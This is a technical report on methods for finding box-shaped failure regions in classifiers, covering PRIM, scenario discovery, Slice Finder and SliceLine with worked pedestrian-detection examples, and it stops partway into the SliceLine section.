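# Finding box-shaped failure regions in deployed classifiers, and what they show about safety

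## What a failure region is and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as pedestrian or no pedestrian. Developers usually report its quality as the share of labelled test cases it gets right. That number doesn't show the conditions under which the classifier goes wrong, which anyone deciding where it may operate needs to know. A *failure region* is a part of the space of possible inputs, or of the features that describe them, where the classifier's error rate is well above its average. Statisticians, policy analysts and computer scientists have built methods that search for failure regions automatically and describe each one as a *box*, also called an axis-aligned region or hyperrectangle. A box specifies a range or set of values for each of a few named features, and an input must meet all of these conditions to fall inside it.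 For example, "distance over 40 metres and illuminance under 10 lux" is a box.

### Why an average hides concentrated failure

An average weights each group of cases by its size, so a classifier can do very badly on a small group without changing the average much. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using census data, where a classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The paper measures the classifier's log loss, which is zero for a perfect classifier and 0.693 for one that always gives both outcomes a 50% probability. The loss over all 30,000 people is 0.35, which might seem acceptable, but it is 0.49 for people with a master's degree and 0.56 for people with a doctorate, not far below the loss from fifty-fifty guesses. Only about 400 people in the data hold a doctorate, so removing them all would lower the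 overall loss from 0.35 to roughly 0.347.

In medicine this effect is called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients, typically those that are rare, badly labelled or hard to tell apart from their neighbours. A good score on fresh test data does not rule out such failures if nobody has labelled the subsets. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) recommends that developers evaluate separately by patient group, medical characteristics and scanning equipment, but describes identifying at-risk subsets as a major challenge that takes extensive knowledge of the use case. Automatic search aims to reduce how much of that knowledge is needed.

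Consider an invented example. A pedestrian classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 labelled images, an error rate of 5%. In 600 of the images the person or object in question is more than 40 metres away and the illuminance is below 10 lux, roughly a street at night under its lamps. The classifier gets 180 of those 600 wrong. Had the errors fallen evenly over the data, the group would hold about 30. The overall rate is the weighted sum of two very different ones:

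$$0.06 \times 30\% + 0.94 \times 3.4\% \approx 5\%$$

The weights depend on which images were collected. If the same classifier were used on country roads in winter, where distant and dark scenes might make up 30% of what the camera records, its overall error rate would be 11.4%, assuming the two rates stay the same.

### The task, and what counts as a box

The search starts from a table with one row per labelled case. Row $i$ holds the case's features $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{id}$ and an *error indicator* $e_i$, which is 1 if the classifier was wrong on that case and 0 if it was right. The search tries to explain $e_i$, and it uses the original classes only if someone adds them as features.

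A table like this can also be used to train a second classifier that predicts failure, as *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) does for a network that outlines cancers in medical images. The second classifier outputs a failure probability for each image and a score for how much each feature contributed. These scores can show that lighting matters, but not the lux level below which it matters or which other features it matters in combination with. A box specifies both, but its shape is much cruder.

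Formally, a box is a product of one set per feature,

$$B = S_1 \times S_2 \times \cdots \times S_d ,$$

where $S_j$ is an interval $[a_j, b_j]$ if feature $j$ is numeric and a set of allowed values if it is categorical. A case lies in $B$ when $z_{ij} \in S_j$ for every $j$. If $S_j$ takes in the whole range of feature $j$, the box sets no condition on that feature; otherwise $j$ is a *restricted dimension*. The pedestrian box restricts two dimensions, with distance in $(40, \infty)$ and illuminance in $[0, 10)$, and leaves weather, time of day and everything else free. The form allows "or" within a feature but never between features: "rain or snow" is a legitimate value set for weather, while "far away or dark" takes two boxes.

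A *slice* is the subset of a dataset that satisfies a given description, and a box picks out one kind of slice. Chung and colleagues divide numeric features into ranges, such as ages 20 to 30, and then describe each slice with conditions joined by "and", such as country = DE and gender = Male. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) calls each condition a "selector" and the conjunction a "pattern". Both papers' conjunctions count as boxes in this report.

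Dazard, Choe and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods*, state the search problem in a general form that carries over directly. Given a target function on the input space, find a region where its average is significantly larger than its average over the whole space, subject to the region holding at least some minimum share $\beta_0$ of the cases. Put the error indicator in place of the target and the problem reads: find $B$ such that

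$$\bar e_B > \bar e \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n_B}{n} \geq \beta_0 ,$$

where $\bar e_B$ is the average of $e$ inside the box, $\bar e$ its average over all cases, and $n_B$ and $n$ are the corresponding numbers of cases. Without the minimum share the problem has a silly solution, since a tiny box around a single misclassified image has an error rate of 100%.

If errors filled a box exactly, with every case inside it wrong and every case outside it right, one could find it by drawing the tightest box around the errors. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) restates the standard result from learning theory that, to get within error $\epsilon$ of the true box with probability $1-\delta$, this rule needs on the order of $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ labelled cases, which grows only linearly with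 the number of features. Classifier errors don't separate this cleanly from correct cases. In the pedestrian data, 420 images inside the box are classified correctly and 320 errors lie outside it, so the tightest box around all 500 errors would probably contain nearly all the images.

Trying every box soon takes a lot of computation. With ten features of five values each, there are $6^{10}$ boxes, or about 60 million, if each feature is either fixed at one value or left free. Allowing ranges of neighbouring values raises the count to $15^{10}$, over 500 billion.

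### Five measures of a box

Let $E$ be the total number of errors and $E_B$ the number inside the box. The table gives the definitions, with values from the invented example. The last row adds the error rate outside the box.

| Measure | Formula | Pedestrian box |
|---|---|---|
| Support | $n_B / n$ | 600 / 10,000 = 6% |
| Density | $E_B / n_B$ | 180 / 600 = 30% |
| Coverage | $E_B / E$ | 180 / 500 = 36% |
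| Lift | $(E_B / n_B) \,/\, (E / n)$ | 30% / 5% = 6 |
| Restricted dimensions | number of features on which $B$ sets a condition | 2 |
| Error rate outside | $(E - E_B) / (n - n_B)$ | 320 / 9,400 = 3.4% |

Density and coverage, the terms used in policy analysis, are the same quantities as precision and recall in machine learning (Arzamasov, 2019, *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*). Coverage equals support times lift (here $0.06 \times 6 = 0.36$), so any two of the three determine the third. Because density cannot exceed 100%, lift cannot exceed 20 for a classifier with a 5% error rate, or 4 for one with a 25% error rate. A lift of 3 is therefore unremarkable for the first classifier but close to the maximum for the second. Within one dataset, density and lift rank boxes identically, so a search can maximise either.

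No single box is best on every measure. The box that contains the whole dataset has a coverage of 100%, a density of 5% and a lift of 1, so it doesn't show where errors are concentrated. A box around one error has a density of 100% and the maximum lift of 20, but a coverage of only 0.2%. Useful boxes lie between these extremes, and extra conditions tend to raise density but reduce coverage and make the box harder to read. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, says that the measures conflict and that no all-purpose objective function exists. He recommends producing many candidate boxes along the trade-off and letting a person choose. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, treats coverage, density and the number of restricted dimensions as separate objectives for the same reason.

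The number of restricted dimensions is a rough measure of how readable a box is. Two conditions on obscure sensor settings may be harder to understand than two on distance and light, even though the count is the same. The count does at least penalise a box with eight conditions, which would be hard to remember.

All of these figures describe only the labelled cases used to compute them. A search that picks the worst-looking of many candidate regions tends to pick one that looks worse than it is, so a reliable density estimate requires *held-out data*, which are labelled cases the search did not use.

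### Pixels, features and metadata

A box needs axes, and the choice of axes decides what it can express. There are three candidate spaces.

The *raw input space* holds exactly what the classifier receives. A colour image of 200 by 100 pixels is 60,000 numbers, and a condition on one of them might be "the red value in row 40, column 17 lies between 90 and 120". Such a condition means nothing to a person. It is also fragile, because shifting the camera slightly moves the same pedestrian onto other pixels and possibly out of the box. Darkness and distance are properties of the whole scene, so ranges on individual pixels capture them poorly.

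The axes of *feature space* are quantities computed from the input. For an image, they may be simple measurements such as average brightness or sharpness, scores for visual concepts, or the numbers in a neural network's internal representation of the image (its embedding, whose individual axes usually have no stated meaning). For a classifier that works on tables, the raw inputs and the features are mostly the same. The census classifier takes education and occupation as inputs, so a box on education is immediately understandable.

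*Metadata space* consists of named attributes recorded or inferred for each case, whether or not the classifier receives them. The pedestrian classifier receives only pixels, but a laser scanner might provide the distance and a light sensor the illuminance. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), splitting results by measured metadata such as age and sex is current standard practice in medical imaging.

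Searches for boxes nearly always run in feature or metadata space, because a range on one axis there can correspond to a real-world condition. If nobody recorded the lighting and no feature serves as a proxy for it, a search cannot return a box about lighting, however badly the classifier performs in the dark. It will return either nothing or the closest condition in the table, perhaps "camera 3".

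### Why people want boxes

Many methods group errors more flexibly than boxes do. The usual comparison is clustering, which puts similar cases together. Chung and colleagues object that the members of a cluster can still differ widely in their feature values, so someone has to go through the examples and guess what they share. This isn't necessary with a box, because it is defined by the ranges of feature values that its members share.

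Other people can also check a stated condition. An engineer who doubts the pedestrian box can collect new images at 50 metres and 5 lux and see whether the errors recur. There is no equally direct way to collect new images that belong to "cluster 17".

The most important use of a box for safety is to help define a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it is designed and permitted to operate. Siegl and colleagues propose using discovered subgroups to decide for which population a model is safe to deploy. In their illustration, a diagnostic model does badly on women from rural areas and very well on male teenagers, and practitioners may choose to use it only for the teenagers. In the pedestrian example, a vehicle that handed over control whenever both conditions held would still handle 94% of the images, with an error rate of 3.4%. To do this, the vehicle must detect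 both conditions. A light sensor can measure lux, but the distance to a pedestrian whom the classifier has just missed is harder to measure. Without a second sensor, the vehicle might have to hand over control whenever the light is "under 10 lux", a larger region that includes many images the classifier handles well.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistical version dates from Friedman and Fisher's *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999), which aims to find subregions of an input space where some output is considerably larger than its average, and to describe them with simple rules. Their procedure, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), is still widely used.

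Software testers arrived at failure regions by a separate route. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, define one as a group of inputs that cluster together and make a program fail, and cite a run of earlier studies which found that such inputs do tend to be contiguous. (In that literature "failure rate" means the size of the region as a share of all possible inputs, which is closer to support than to density.)

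Policy analysts use PRIM for a method they call scenario discovery. They simulate a proposed policy under many combinations of uncertain conditions, mark the runs in which it misses its goals, and look for boxes around those runs. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied an early version to water management in California. A more recent example, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), labels vulnerable cases 1 and the rest 0. Machine learning researchers took up the problem later and called it slice finding. The system in the census study by Chung and colleagues is an early example.

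Much of what is known about how box searches behave comes from the policy work, where the data differ from a classifier's test set in a way that affects the measures. According to Arzamasov, when nobody knows how likely the various conditions are, analysts usually draw the simulation inputs uniformly, so support is a share of the volume of the input space. On a classifier's test set, support is a share of the cases that somebody happened to collect, so a dangerous combination of conditions may occupy a large volume but contain only a handful of images.

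## The patient rule induction method

There are hundreds of billions of possible boxes, too many to check one by one, so practical searches examine only a small part of them. The patient rule induction method (PRIM) starts with a box that contains every case and repeatedly removes the thin strip whose removal most raises the error rate of the remaining cases. The method is patient in that each cut is small. In *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, Friedman and Fisher contrasted this strategy with most rule learners, which they called greedy, and with decision trees, which they called semi-greedy. PRIM is also greedy in the usual computer science sense, because it takes the best next cut without looking ahead.

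### Peeling, pasting and covering

PRIM shrinks the box by *peeling*. For each numeric feature, it considers two cuts, one removing the fraction α of cases in the box with the lowest values and the other removing the fraction α with the highest. *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART* (Ott and Hapfelmeier, 2017) gives 0.05 to 0.1 as the usual range for this peeling fraction. For a categorical feature, each possible cut removes all the cases in the box with one particular value. PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest error rate in the box, then repeats the process on the smaller box until its support reaches a user-set minimum, β₀.

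Peeling can remove too much, because each cut is the best one only given the cuts before it. *Pasting* reverses the process by trying a thin strip on each side of the finished box, adding the best one, and repeating until the error rate inside the box would fall. This step seems to matter little. Arzamasov ran PRIM with and without it on 33 test problems and got almost identical results.

To find a second region, PRIM removes the cases in the first box from the table and repeats the whole search on the rest. This is *covering*. With the error indicator as target, the procedure looks like this:

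```
input: cases with features z and error indicator e,
       peeling fraction alpha, minimum support beta0, held-out cases

repeat
    B = box containing all remaining cases
    trajectory = [B]
    while support of B > beta0
        for each numeric feature j
            candidate: cases in B below the alpha-quantile of z_j
            candidate: cases in B above the (1 - alpha)-quantile of z_j
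        for each categorical feature j and each value v
            candidate: cases in B with z_j = v
        cut the candidate whose removal leaves the highest mean of e
        add the new B to trajectory
    compute density and coverage of every box in trajectory
        on the held-out cases
    the user picks one box from trajectory
    paste strips onto it while the mean of e does not fall
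    report the box and remove its cases
until no remaining box is dense enough for the user
```

After covering, the second rule applies only to cases outside the first box. If the two boxes overlap, PRIM calculates the second box's density without the cases in the overlap, so someone who applies the second rule on its own will get a different error rate.

PRIM can also handle missing values, which are common in metadata. It treats "missing" as a value of its own and peels or pastes all such cases together. Ott and Hapfelmeier point out that if "missing" appears in a rule, the gaps are probably not random. In the pedestrian data, such a rule might point to a group of vehicles with a broken light sensor.

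### What patience buys, and where it runs out

After $j$ peels, the box holds a share $(1-\alpha)^j$ of the cases. At $\alpha = 0.05$, 55 peels reduce the box to 6% support, the size of the pedestrian box, since $0.95^{55} \approx 0.06$. A method that halves the data at each step reaches that size in about four steps. A bad halving discards half of the remaining data, including perhaps half of the failure region, while a bad peel discards only 5% and leaves dozens of later peels to make up for it.

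The price is that the strips become very small. The strip that PRIM considers after $j$ peels holds

$$n_j = \alpha (1-\alpha)^j N$$

cases, where $N$ is the number of cases at the start. If the true error rate in the strip is $\mu$, then the rate computed from those cases has, as Arzamasov derives, a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n_j} .$$

The table applies this to the pedestrian example. The assumptions are that each of the two conditions holds for about a quarter of the images, independently of the other, and that the error rate is 30% everywhere inside the region and 3.4% everywhere outside it. Every peel is also assumed to be correct, so PRIM removes only near or bright images. The last column gives the standard error of a strip's error rate when the strip is no different from the rest of the box.

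| Peels made | Cases left | Density | Coverage | Cases in next strip | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5.0% | 100% | 500 | 1.0 point |
| 14 | 4,877 | 6.7% | 65% | 244 | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 2,503 | 9.8% | 49% | 125 | 2.7 points |
| 41 | 1,221 | 16.5% | 40% | 61 | 4.8 points |
| 54 | 627 | 28.9% | 36% | 31 | 8.1 points |

By the 55th peel, the standard error is eight times as large as at the first. The smaller strip accounts for a factor of four, and the higher error rate accounts for a factor of two because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome grows as its probability approaches 50%.

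PRIM makes the problem of noisy estimates worse because it removes the strip with the lowest estimated error rate. With ten features, it compares about 20 strips at every step. Suppose the box has just reached the edge of the region, so that all 20 strips have a true error rate of about 30%. If each estimate has a standard error of 8 points, the lowest of the 20 will typically be near 15%. PRIM cuts that strip, and the box's apparent density rises from 30% to about 30.8%, although its true error rate is still about 30%. After ten or fifteen such peels, the box has several meaningless conditions and a density that new data would not reproduce.

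The first few peels are unreliable for a different reason. A strip of the 500 nearest images should contain about 17 errors, and a strip cut along an irrelevant feature about 25. But these counts vary by about five from chance alone, and 16 of the 20 strips belong to irrelevant features. The lowest count among those 16 will often be 17 or less, so the first cut may well be on a feature unrelated to the failures. Peels are most reliable in the middle of the run, when errors in the box are dense enough to distinguish relevant strips from irrelevant ones and each strip still holds over a hundred cases.

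Arzamasov gives an example in which PRIM restricts irrelevant inputs on a small dataset. The outcome depends on two of five inputs, with $y = 1$ when $x_1 > 0.6$ and $x_2 > 0.8$, except that 0.2% of labels are flipped at random. A sample of 100 points contained nine positive cases. These did not span the full range of the three irrelevant inputs, so PRIM trimmed the margins of those inputs without losing any positive cases. It also had to stop at 20 points, at least 11 of which were negative. Across a larger set of test functions on which PRIM restricted too many inputs, increasing the sample from 400 to 1,600 points only reduced the average number of irrelevant inputs it restricted from 2.8 to 2.2.

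### Choosing a box from the curve

PRIM outputs a sequence of nested boxes, one per peel. Plotting each box's density against its coverage gives the *density-coverage curve*, which starts at the whole dataset, with full coverage and the average error rate, and rises as coverage falls. Under the assumptions of the table, the curve would rise until the box matched the failure region, at 36% coverage and 30% density. A user should stop peeling there, because further peels would remove errors and correct cases in the same proportion, lowering coverage while density stayed at 30%.

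The corner tends to disappear on the data that PRIM searched, because selection keeps raising the apparent density. To see it, the user has to compute the curve on held-out data. Arzamasov's version of the algorithm finds the box with the highest mean on a validation set, returns it along with all the larger boxes before it, and discards the rest. Dazard and colleagues note that critics of the original PRIM had complained that it lacked any validation procedure, and they use repeated cross-validation to decide how many peels to make. This wastes less data than setting aside a fixed validation set, which matters if a classifier has made only a few hundred errors.

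With real data, the curve rarely shows an obvious stopping point. Ott and Hapfelmeier, for example, got a smooth curve when they ran PRIM on records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 35% of whom had tested positive for diabetes. They therefore looked for the largest box in which at least 80% tested positive. A threshold of 70% would have given different boxes. The box they found held 140 women and set conditions on glucose, skin-fold thickness, insulin, body mass index and age. Covering then produced three more boxes of 29 to 37 women each, with positive rates between 81% and 83%. The remaining 533 women had a positive rate of about 15%.

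The user's requirements also determine whether PRIM can return no box. In simulations by Ott and Hapfelmeier with no real subgroup in the data, PRIM returned a box in every run when they specified only its size. When they required a high minimum average instead, it returned one in 5% to 11% of runs with 250 cases and in 12% to 20% of runs with 1,000. The rate probably rose because they kept the minimum box size at seven cases, and a larger dataset has more places where seven extreme cases can occur together.

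### Scenario discovery, and one run in numbers

Analysts have used PRIM most systematically in scenario discovery, which Bryant describes as one step in a cycle of policy analysis. They propose a strategy, find the conditions under which it fails, look for ways to reduce that vulnerability, and begin again with the improved strategy. The box is the "scenario" they show to decision-makers. Bryant's software, sdtoolkit, adapted PRIM for this purpose with trade-off curves, plots that show how many features each box restricts, and tests of whether each restriction is needed.

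Analysts must also choose how many simulations to run. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* describes the usual sampling plan, the Latin hypercube, which divides each input's range into as many intervals as there are runs and places exactly one run in each. The paper repeats a rule of thumb that $n$ runs are enough for $k$ inputs if $n^{1/k}$ is at least 1.5 to 3. This is roughly the number of levels each input would have if the runs formed a full grid. A test set of 10,000 images with 20 metadata features gives 1.6, which is barely acceptable, and real images cover the inputs less evenly than a Latin hypercube because they cluster in ordinary conditions.

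*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software library, applies PRIM to data that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010. The data come from 882 simulations of an energy policy with nine uncertain inputs. Of these simulations, 89 are cases of interest, a base rate of 10%. The tutorial sets α to 0.1. PRIM's last box contains 45 simulations, all cases of interest, so its density is 1.0 and its coverage is 0.51. The box restricts six of the nine inputs.

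A perfect density might look like the best possible result, but this box misses half the cases and needs six conditions. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing an earlier point on the curve, box 21, which has a density of 0.77, a coverage of 0.75 and four conditions. They concern the total biomass, the elasticity of demand, the price of a backstop fuel and the cost of cellulosic fuel. Dropping the last of these gives the final box:

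| Box | Points | Cases of interest | Density | Coverage | Restricted dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last box of the peeling | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 6 |
| Box 21 | 87 | 67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Box 21 without the cost condition | 95 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 3 |

All these figures come from the points that PRIM searched, so they are likely to be too high.

The tutorial then removes the 95 points and searches for a second box among the remaining 787, which contain 21 cases of interest. PRIM finds one with a density of 0.35 and rejects it because the threshold is 0.8. (The tutorial calls this figure coverage, but the exact value, 0.3542, matches 17 out of 48 and no whole number of cases out of 21 or 89, so it must be a density.) The rejection makes sense for a policy analyst who wants clean scenarios, but a safety engineer would want to see the box, since its density is 13 times the average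 of the remaining points. The pedestrian box, with a density of 30%, would also fail a threshold of 0.8. Anyone who uses scenario discovery software to study a classifier's errors therefore needs to lower the threshold first.

### Removing conditions that came from noise

Bryant and Lempert's *quasi-p-value* is a check on each condition in a box. It asks how likely it is that the condition would raise the density as much as it did if it were irrelevant. In the tutorial's run, the box without the cost condition holds 95 points, 68 of them of interest. The condition shrinks it to 87 points with 67 of interest. If it had picked those 87 without regard to the outcome, each would be of interest with a probability of 68/95, and the chance of getting 67 or more is

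$$P(X \ge 67) \approx 0.16, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(87,\ 68/95) .$$

That is unremarkable, so the tutorial drops the condition. The values for the other three lie between $10^{-16}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. They are called "quasi" because PRIM chose each cut for its effect on the same data, so small values occur more often than the formula suggests. A proper correction requires additional methods.

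The tutorial also reruns PRIM on ten resamples of the data and counts how often each input reappears in the box's definition. The three strong conditions reappeared in all ten resamples, and the cost condition reappeared in nine despite its weak quasi-p-value. But resamples share most of their points with the original data, so a pattern that arose there by chance tends to reappear in them. I therefore don't think a high reappearance rate does much to support a condition with a weak quasi-p-value.

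Another refinement, *bumping*, is meant to make the search depend less on a single run. As Arzamasov describes it, bumping repeats the peeling some 50 times, each time on a random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement, and a random subset of the features. It then discards any box that another box matches or beats on both density and coverage in the validation data. Ott and Hapfelmeier recommend varying α as well, and in their experience this matters more than the resampling. The gains are small. On Arzamasov's test problems with 400 points, bumping raised the average area under the density-coverage curve from 41.3 to 42.8, and with 1,600 points it made no consistent difference. On the diabetes data, Ott and Hapfelmeier saw only a slight improvement.

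The *peeling criterion*, by which PRIM ranks candidate cuts, can also cause problems when features are of different types. For example, in a box with a density of 10%, one candidate removes 5% of the cases, none of them errors, and raises the density to 10.5%. Another removes every image taken in clear weather, which is 30% of the cases with an error rate of 5%, and raises the density to 12.1%. PRIM selects the second by default, although it removes 15% of the errors in the box and the first removes none. Dividing each gain in density by the share of cases removed reverses the ranking. Arzamasov cites a study which found that alternative criteria of this general kind help when the inputs are heterogeneous, as metadata nearly always are. For patient survival, Dazard and colleagues rank cuts by measures such as the hazard ratio. For a classifier, one could peel on its log loss instead of the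 error indicator, so that confident mistakes count for more.

### Labelling more data with a surrogate

Arzamasov's method, now known as REDS, addresses PRIM's problem of too few cases per strip by generating more. It first trains a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on the available simulation runs. It then draws 100,000 new points uniformly from the input space, uses the forest to predict the outcome of each, and runs PRIM on the predictions. The forest would be hard for a person to read, but it serves only as a stand-in for the simulator (a *surrogate*), and the final result is still a box.

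Arzamasov compared REDS with ordinary PRIM on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid, with 50 repetitions for each. With 400 runs, the average density of the last box was 81% for ordinary PRIM and between 91% and 93% for REDS, depending on whether the forest supplied yes-or-no labels or probabilities. Ordinary PRIM needed 1,600 runs to reach 91%. The area under the curve shows the same pattern, which is the basis for the paper's claim that REDS saves 75% of the simulation runs. REDS also produced more stable boxes. Two boxes from independent samples of 400 runs shared 53% of their combined volume when the forest supplied yes-or-no labels, compared with 43% for ordinary PRIM.

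The surrogate removes one kind of error and adds another. With enough new points the random variation in each strip vanishes, but if the forest is wrong about a strip, further points only repeat the mistake. Let $\mu$ be the strip's true rate and $\mu^a$ the rate according to the forest. REDS estimates the strip better than a direct count of $n$ cases only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu - \mu^a)^2\right] < \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n} .$$

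In one of Arzamasov's examples, a strip held about 20 data points and had a true rate of 8%. Direct counts were typically off by 6 percentage points and the forest by 1.4. In the pedestrian data, the forest would be more accurate than direct counts on the 55th strip if its typical error were below 8 percentage points. On the first strip, which has 500 cases, its error would have to be below 1 percentage point. So a surrogate helps most with the late peels, where ordinary PRIM is weakest.

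It is unclear how much of the 75% would carry over to a classifier's errors, because nobody obtained it on such data. A simulator usually gives the same output for the same input, while a classifier may get 30% of the images in a region wrong with nothing in the metadata to distinguish them from the rest. Encouragingly, when Arzamasov tested REDS with randomly flipped labels, it outperformed PRIM at every noise level short of pure chance. The uniform sampling is a bigger obstacle, because it would produce combinations such as bright sunlight at midnight, and PRIM could draw a box around cases that never occur. A forest trained on 500 errors is also likely to smooth away a small failure region, and the 100,000 new points would then not reflect it.

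### PRIM and decision trees

A decision tree also produces boxes. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), splits the data in two at the feature and threshold that make the two parts most uniform, then splits each part in the same way. Each final part, or leaf, is a box. The leaves cover the whole space without overlapping, so a tree also describes the large areas where the classifier rarely fails.

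The EMA Workbench tutorial fits a tree to the same 882 simulations. The tree's best leaf has two conditions, a density of 0.64 and a coverage of 0.61, compared with a density of 0.72 and a coverage of 0.76 for PRIM's three-condition box. The tree split the region early and could not rejoin the pieces, so part of it lies in an adjacent leaf with a density of 0.43. However, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that trees often achieve better coverage and density than PRIM overall, though they tend to need so many leaves that policy analysts find them less useful.

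Ott and Hapfelmeier ran the most controlled comparison of PRIM and CART. They simulated data with six features, placed one or two boxes in the space of the first two, raised the average outcome inside by varying amounts, and repeated each setting 250 times. PRIM did better with few cases, weak effects and small or multiple subgroups, and CART did better in simple settings. When a single box in the middle of the space held 5% of 250 cases and the outcome inside was raised by two standard deviations, PRIM reported a subgroup in 90% of runs and a pruned tree in 20%. With 1,000 cases, the figures were 100% and 97%. This setup somewhat favored PRIM, because the simulated user had asked for an average of exactly two standard deviations. A small box in the middle is hard for a tree because no single split isolates it, and the first split gains almost nothing. The tree found the box far more often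 when it lay at the edge, where fewer cuts are needed.

Those outcomes were continuous. A binary error indicator creates another problem for trees, because many implementations prune a classification tree by merging leaves that predict the same class. A leaf with 30% errors and a leaf with 3% errors both predict "correct", so pruning may merge them and erase the failure region. Fitting a regression tree to the error indicator avoids this.

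Nannings (2009) compared PRIM with CART on a large clinical database in "PRIM versus CART in subgroup discovery: when patience is harmful", a chapter of the intensive care thesis *Clinical decision support*. PRIM generally did worse. The cause was ordinal scores, which take only a few values, so a cut at any value removes a large chunk of the data at once. PRIM tended to remove a thin strip elsewhere instead, and so missed an important subgroup. Dividing the gain by the number of cases removed would count against these cuts even more, so a criterion that fixes one problem with mixed features can make this one worse. Driving datasets that grade occlusion or rain on a short scale have the same structure, so it would be sensible to fit a tree as well when searching them with PRIM.

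*A Reproducibility Study of Subgroup Discovery Algorithms* (2024) compared PRIM with two newer algorithms and found PRIM more accurate and faster than both.

### PRIM on a model's own errors

None of the results so far comes from running PRIM on a classifier's error indicator. Most published uses of PRIM target real-world outcomes. *An Application of the Patient Rule-Induction Method to Detect Clinically Meaningful Subgroups* looks for patients who benefited from drugs that had failed in phase III trials, and *Automated identification of patient subgroups* (2023) applies PRIM and two other methods to deaths among 14,548 COVID-19 patients in Dutch intensive care units. PRIM runs the same way on any binary target, including a classifier's errors, but that doesn't show how box-shaped those errors are.

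The closest work, *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (Izzo and Melvin, 2025), looks for a box in which a statistical model is accurate rather than one in which it fails. The Cox model predicts how soon an event such as death or engine failure will happen, using a weighted sum of features. It often fits part of a population well and the rest badly. The paper's main algorithm starts small and expands, whereas peeling shrinks a box. It picks a small core group of cases that the model fits, marks the cases elsewhere that could not plausibly follow the same model, and expands a box around the core until it would include a marked case.

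The region outside a box is not itself a box, so finding a box where a model fails does not also give a box where it works. Boxes where the model works may be more useful for deciding where to allow a system to operate, because an operational design domain describes where the system works.

Izzo and Melvin score a candidate box by how well the model predicts which of two cases will fail first. They found that this score can favour a box where the model is wrong over one where it is right, if pairs of cases are easier to tell apart in the first box. Error rates have the same problem when used to find failure regions. PRIM will find the box where a classifier makes the most mistakes, but the inputs in that box, such as dark images of someone 80 metres away, may contain too little information for any classifier to do better.

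## Exhaustive search and rule learning on labelled test data

PRIM chooses each cut without evaluating the boxes that later cuts could produce. Exhaustive methods instead divide every numeric feature into bins in advance and treat every conjunction of conditions, such as "distance 40 to 50 metres and weather = rain", as a candidate. They then use bounds to discard most candidates without evaluating them. Database researchers developed several of these methods to debug machine learning models. As a result, much of the evidence on exhaustive methods comes from model errors, unlike the evidence on PRIM.

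The candidate slices form a *lattice*, with the whole dataset at the top and slices defined by $L$ conditions on different features at level $L$. A slice at level $L$ has $L$ parents, each formed by dropping one condition. It lies inside all of them, so it cannot contain more cases or more errors than any parent. But its error rate can be higher than that of every parent, so a search that only expands the slices with the highest error rates can miss worse ones elsewhere in the lattice.

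### Slice Finder

Slice Finder, the system in the census study by Chung and colleagues, goes through the lattice level by level. It measures how bad a slice is by its *effect size*,

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi_S - \psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}} ,$$

where $\psi_S$ is the average loss in the slice, $\psi_{S'}$ the average loss in the rest of the data, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the loss in each. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the error indicator as the loss, the pedestrian box has an effect size of 0.76.

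Slice Finder returns slices that reach a user-set threshold $T$ and pass a significance test. It returns slices with the fewest conditions first and, among those with the same number of conditions, the largest first. It does not search within a slice it has already returned, because any slice inside it would be smaller and need more conditions to describe.

This rule can make Slice Finder miss the worst region. If darkness and distance each hold independently for about a quarter of the images, as in the PRIM example, "dark" alone covers 2,450 images with 243 errors, an error rate of 9.9% and an effect size of 0.26. At $T = 0.4$, neither "dark" nor "distant" reaches the threshold, so Slice Finder combines them and returns the pedestrian box. At $T = 0.2$, it returns "dark" and "distant" separately and never tries the combination, where the error rate is three times as high. Sagadeeva and Boehm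 (2021) object to the rule for this reason in *SliceLine*. Users can change $T$ with a slider, but they may see no reason to if they already have two plausible slices.

Slice Finder can also search with a decision tree, and Chung and colleagues compared this with the lattice search on the census data. The top five slices from the lattice search had one condition each. Three of them were married people (14,065 cases), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), and the last two together cover nearly the same people as the first. The tree also began with married people, but it splits the data into separate parts, so every later slice had to start with "not married". Those slices needed four or more conditions, and two of them held only seven and five people.

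They also planted errors by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. Lattice search recovered the planted slices more accurately than the tree, and clustering did much worse than either. The test suits lattice search, because the planted regions were conjunctions of the same discrete values that it enumerates.

### SliceLine's score

Sagadeeva and Boehm replaced the threshold and ordering with a single score. In the terms used here, it is

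$$sc = \alpha\,(\text{lift} - 1) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{\text{support}} - 1\right) .$$

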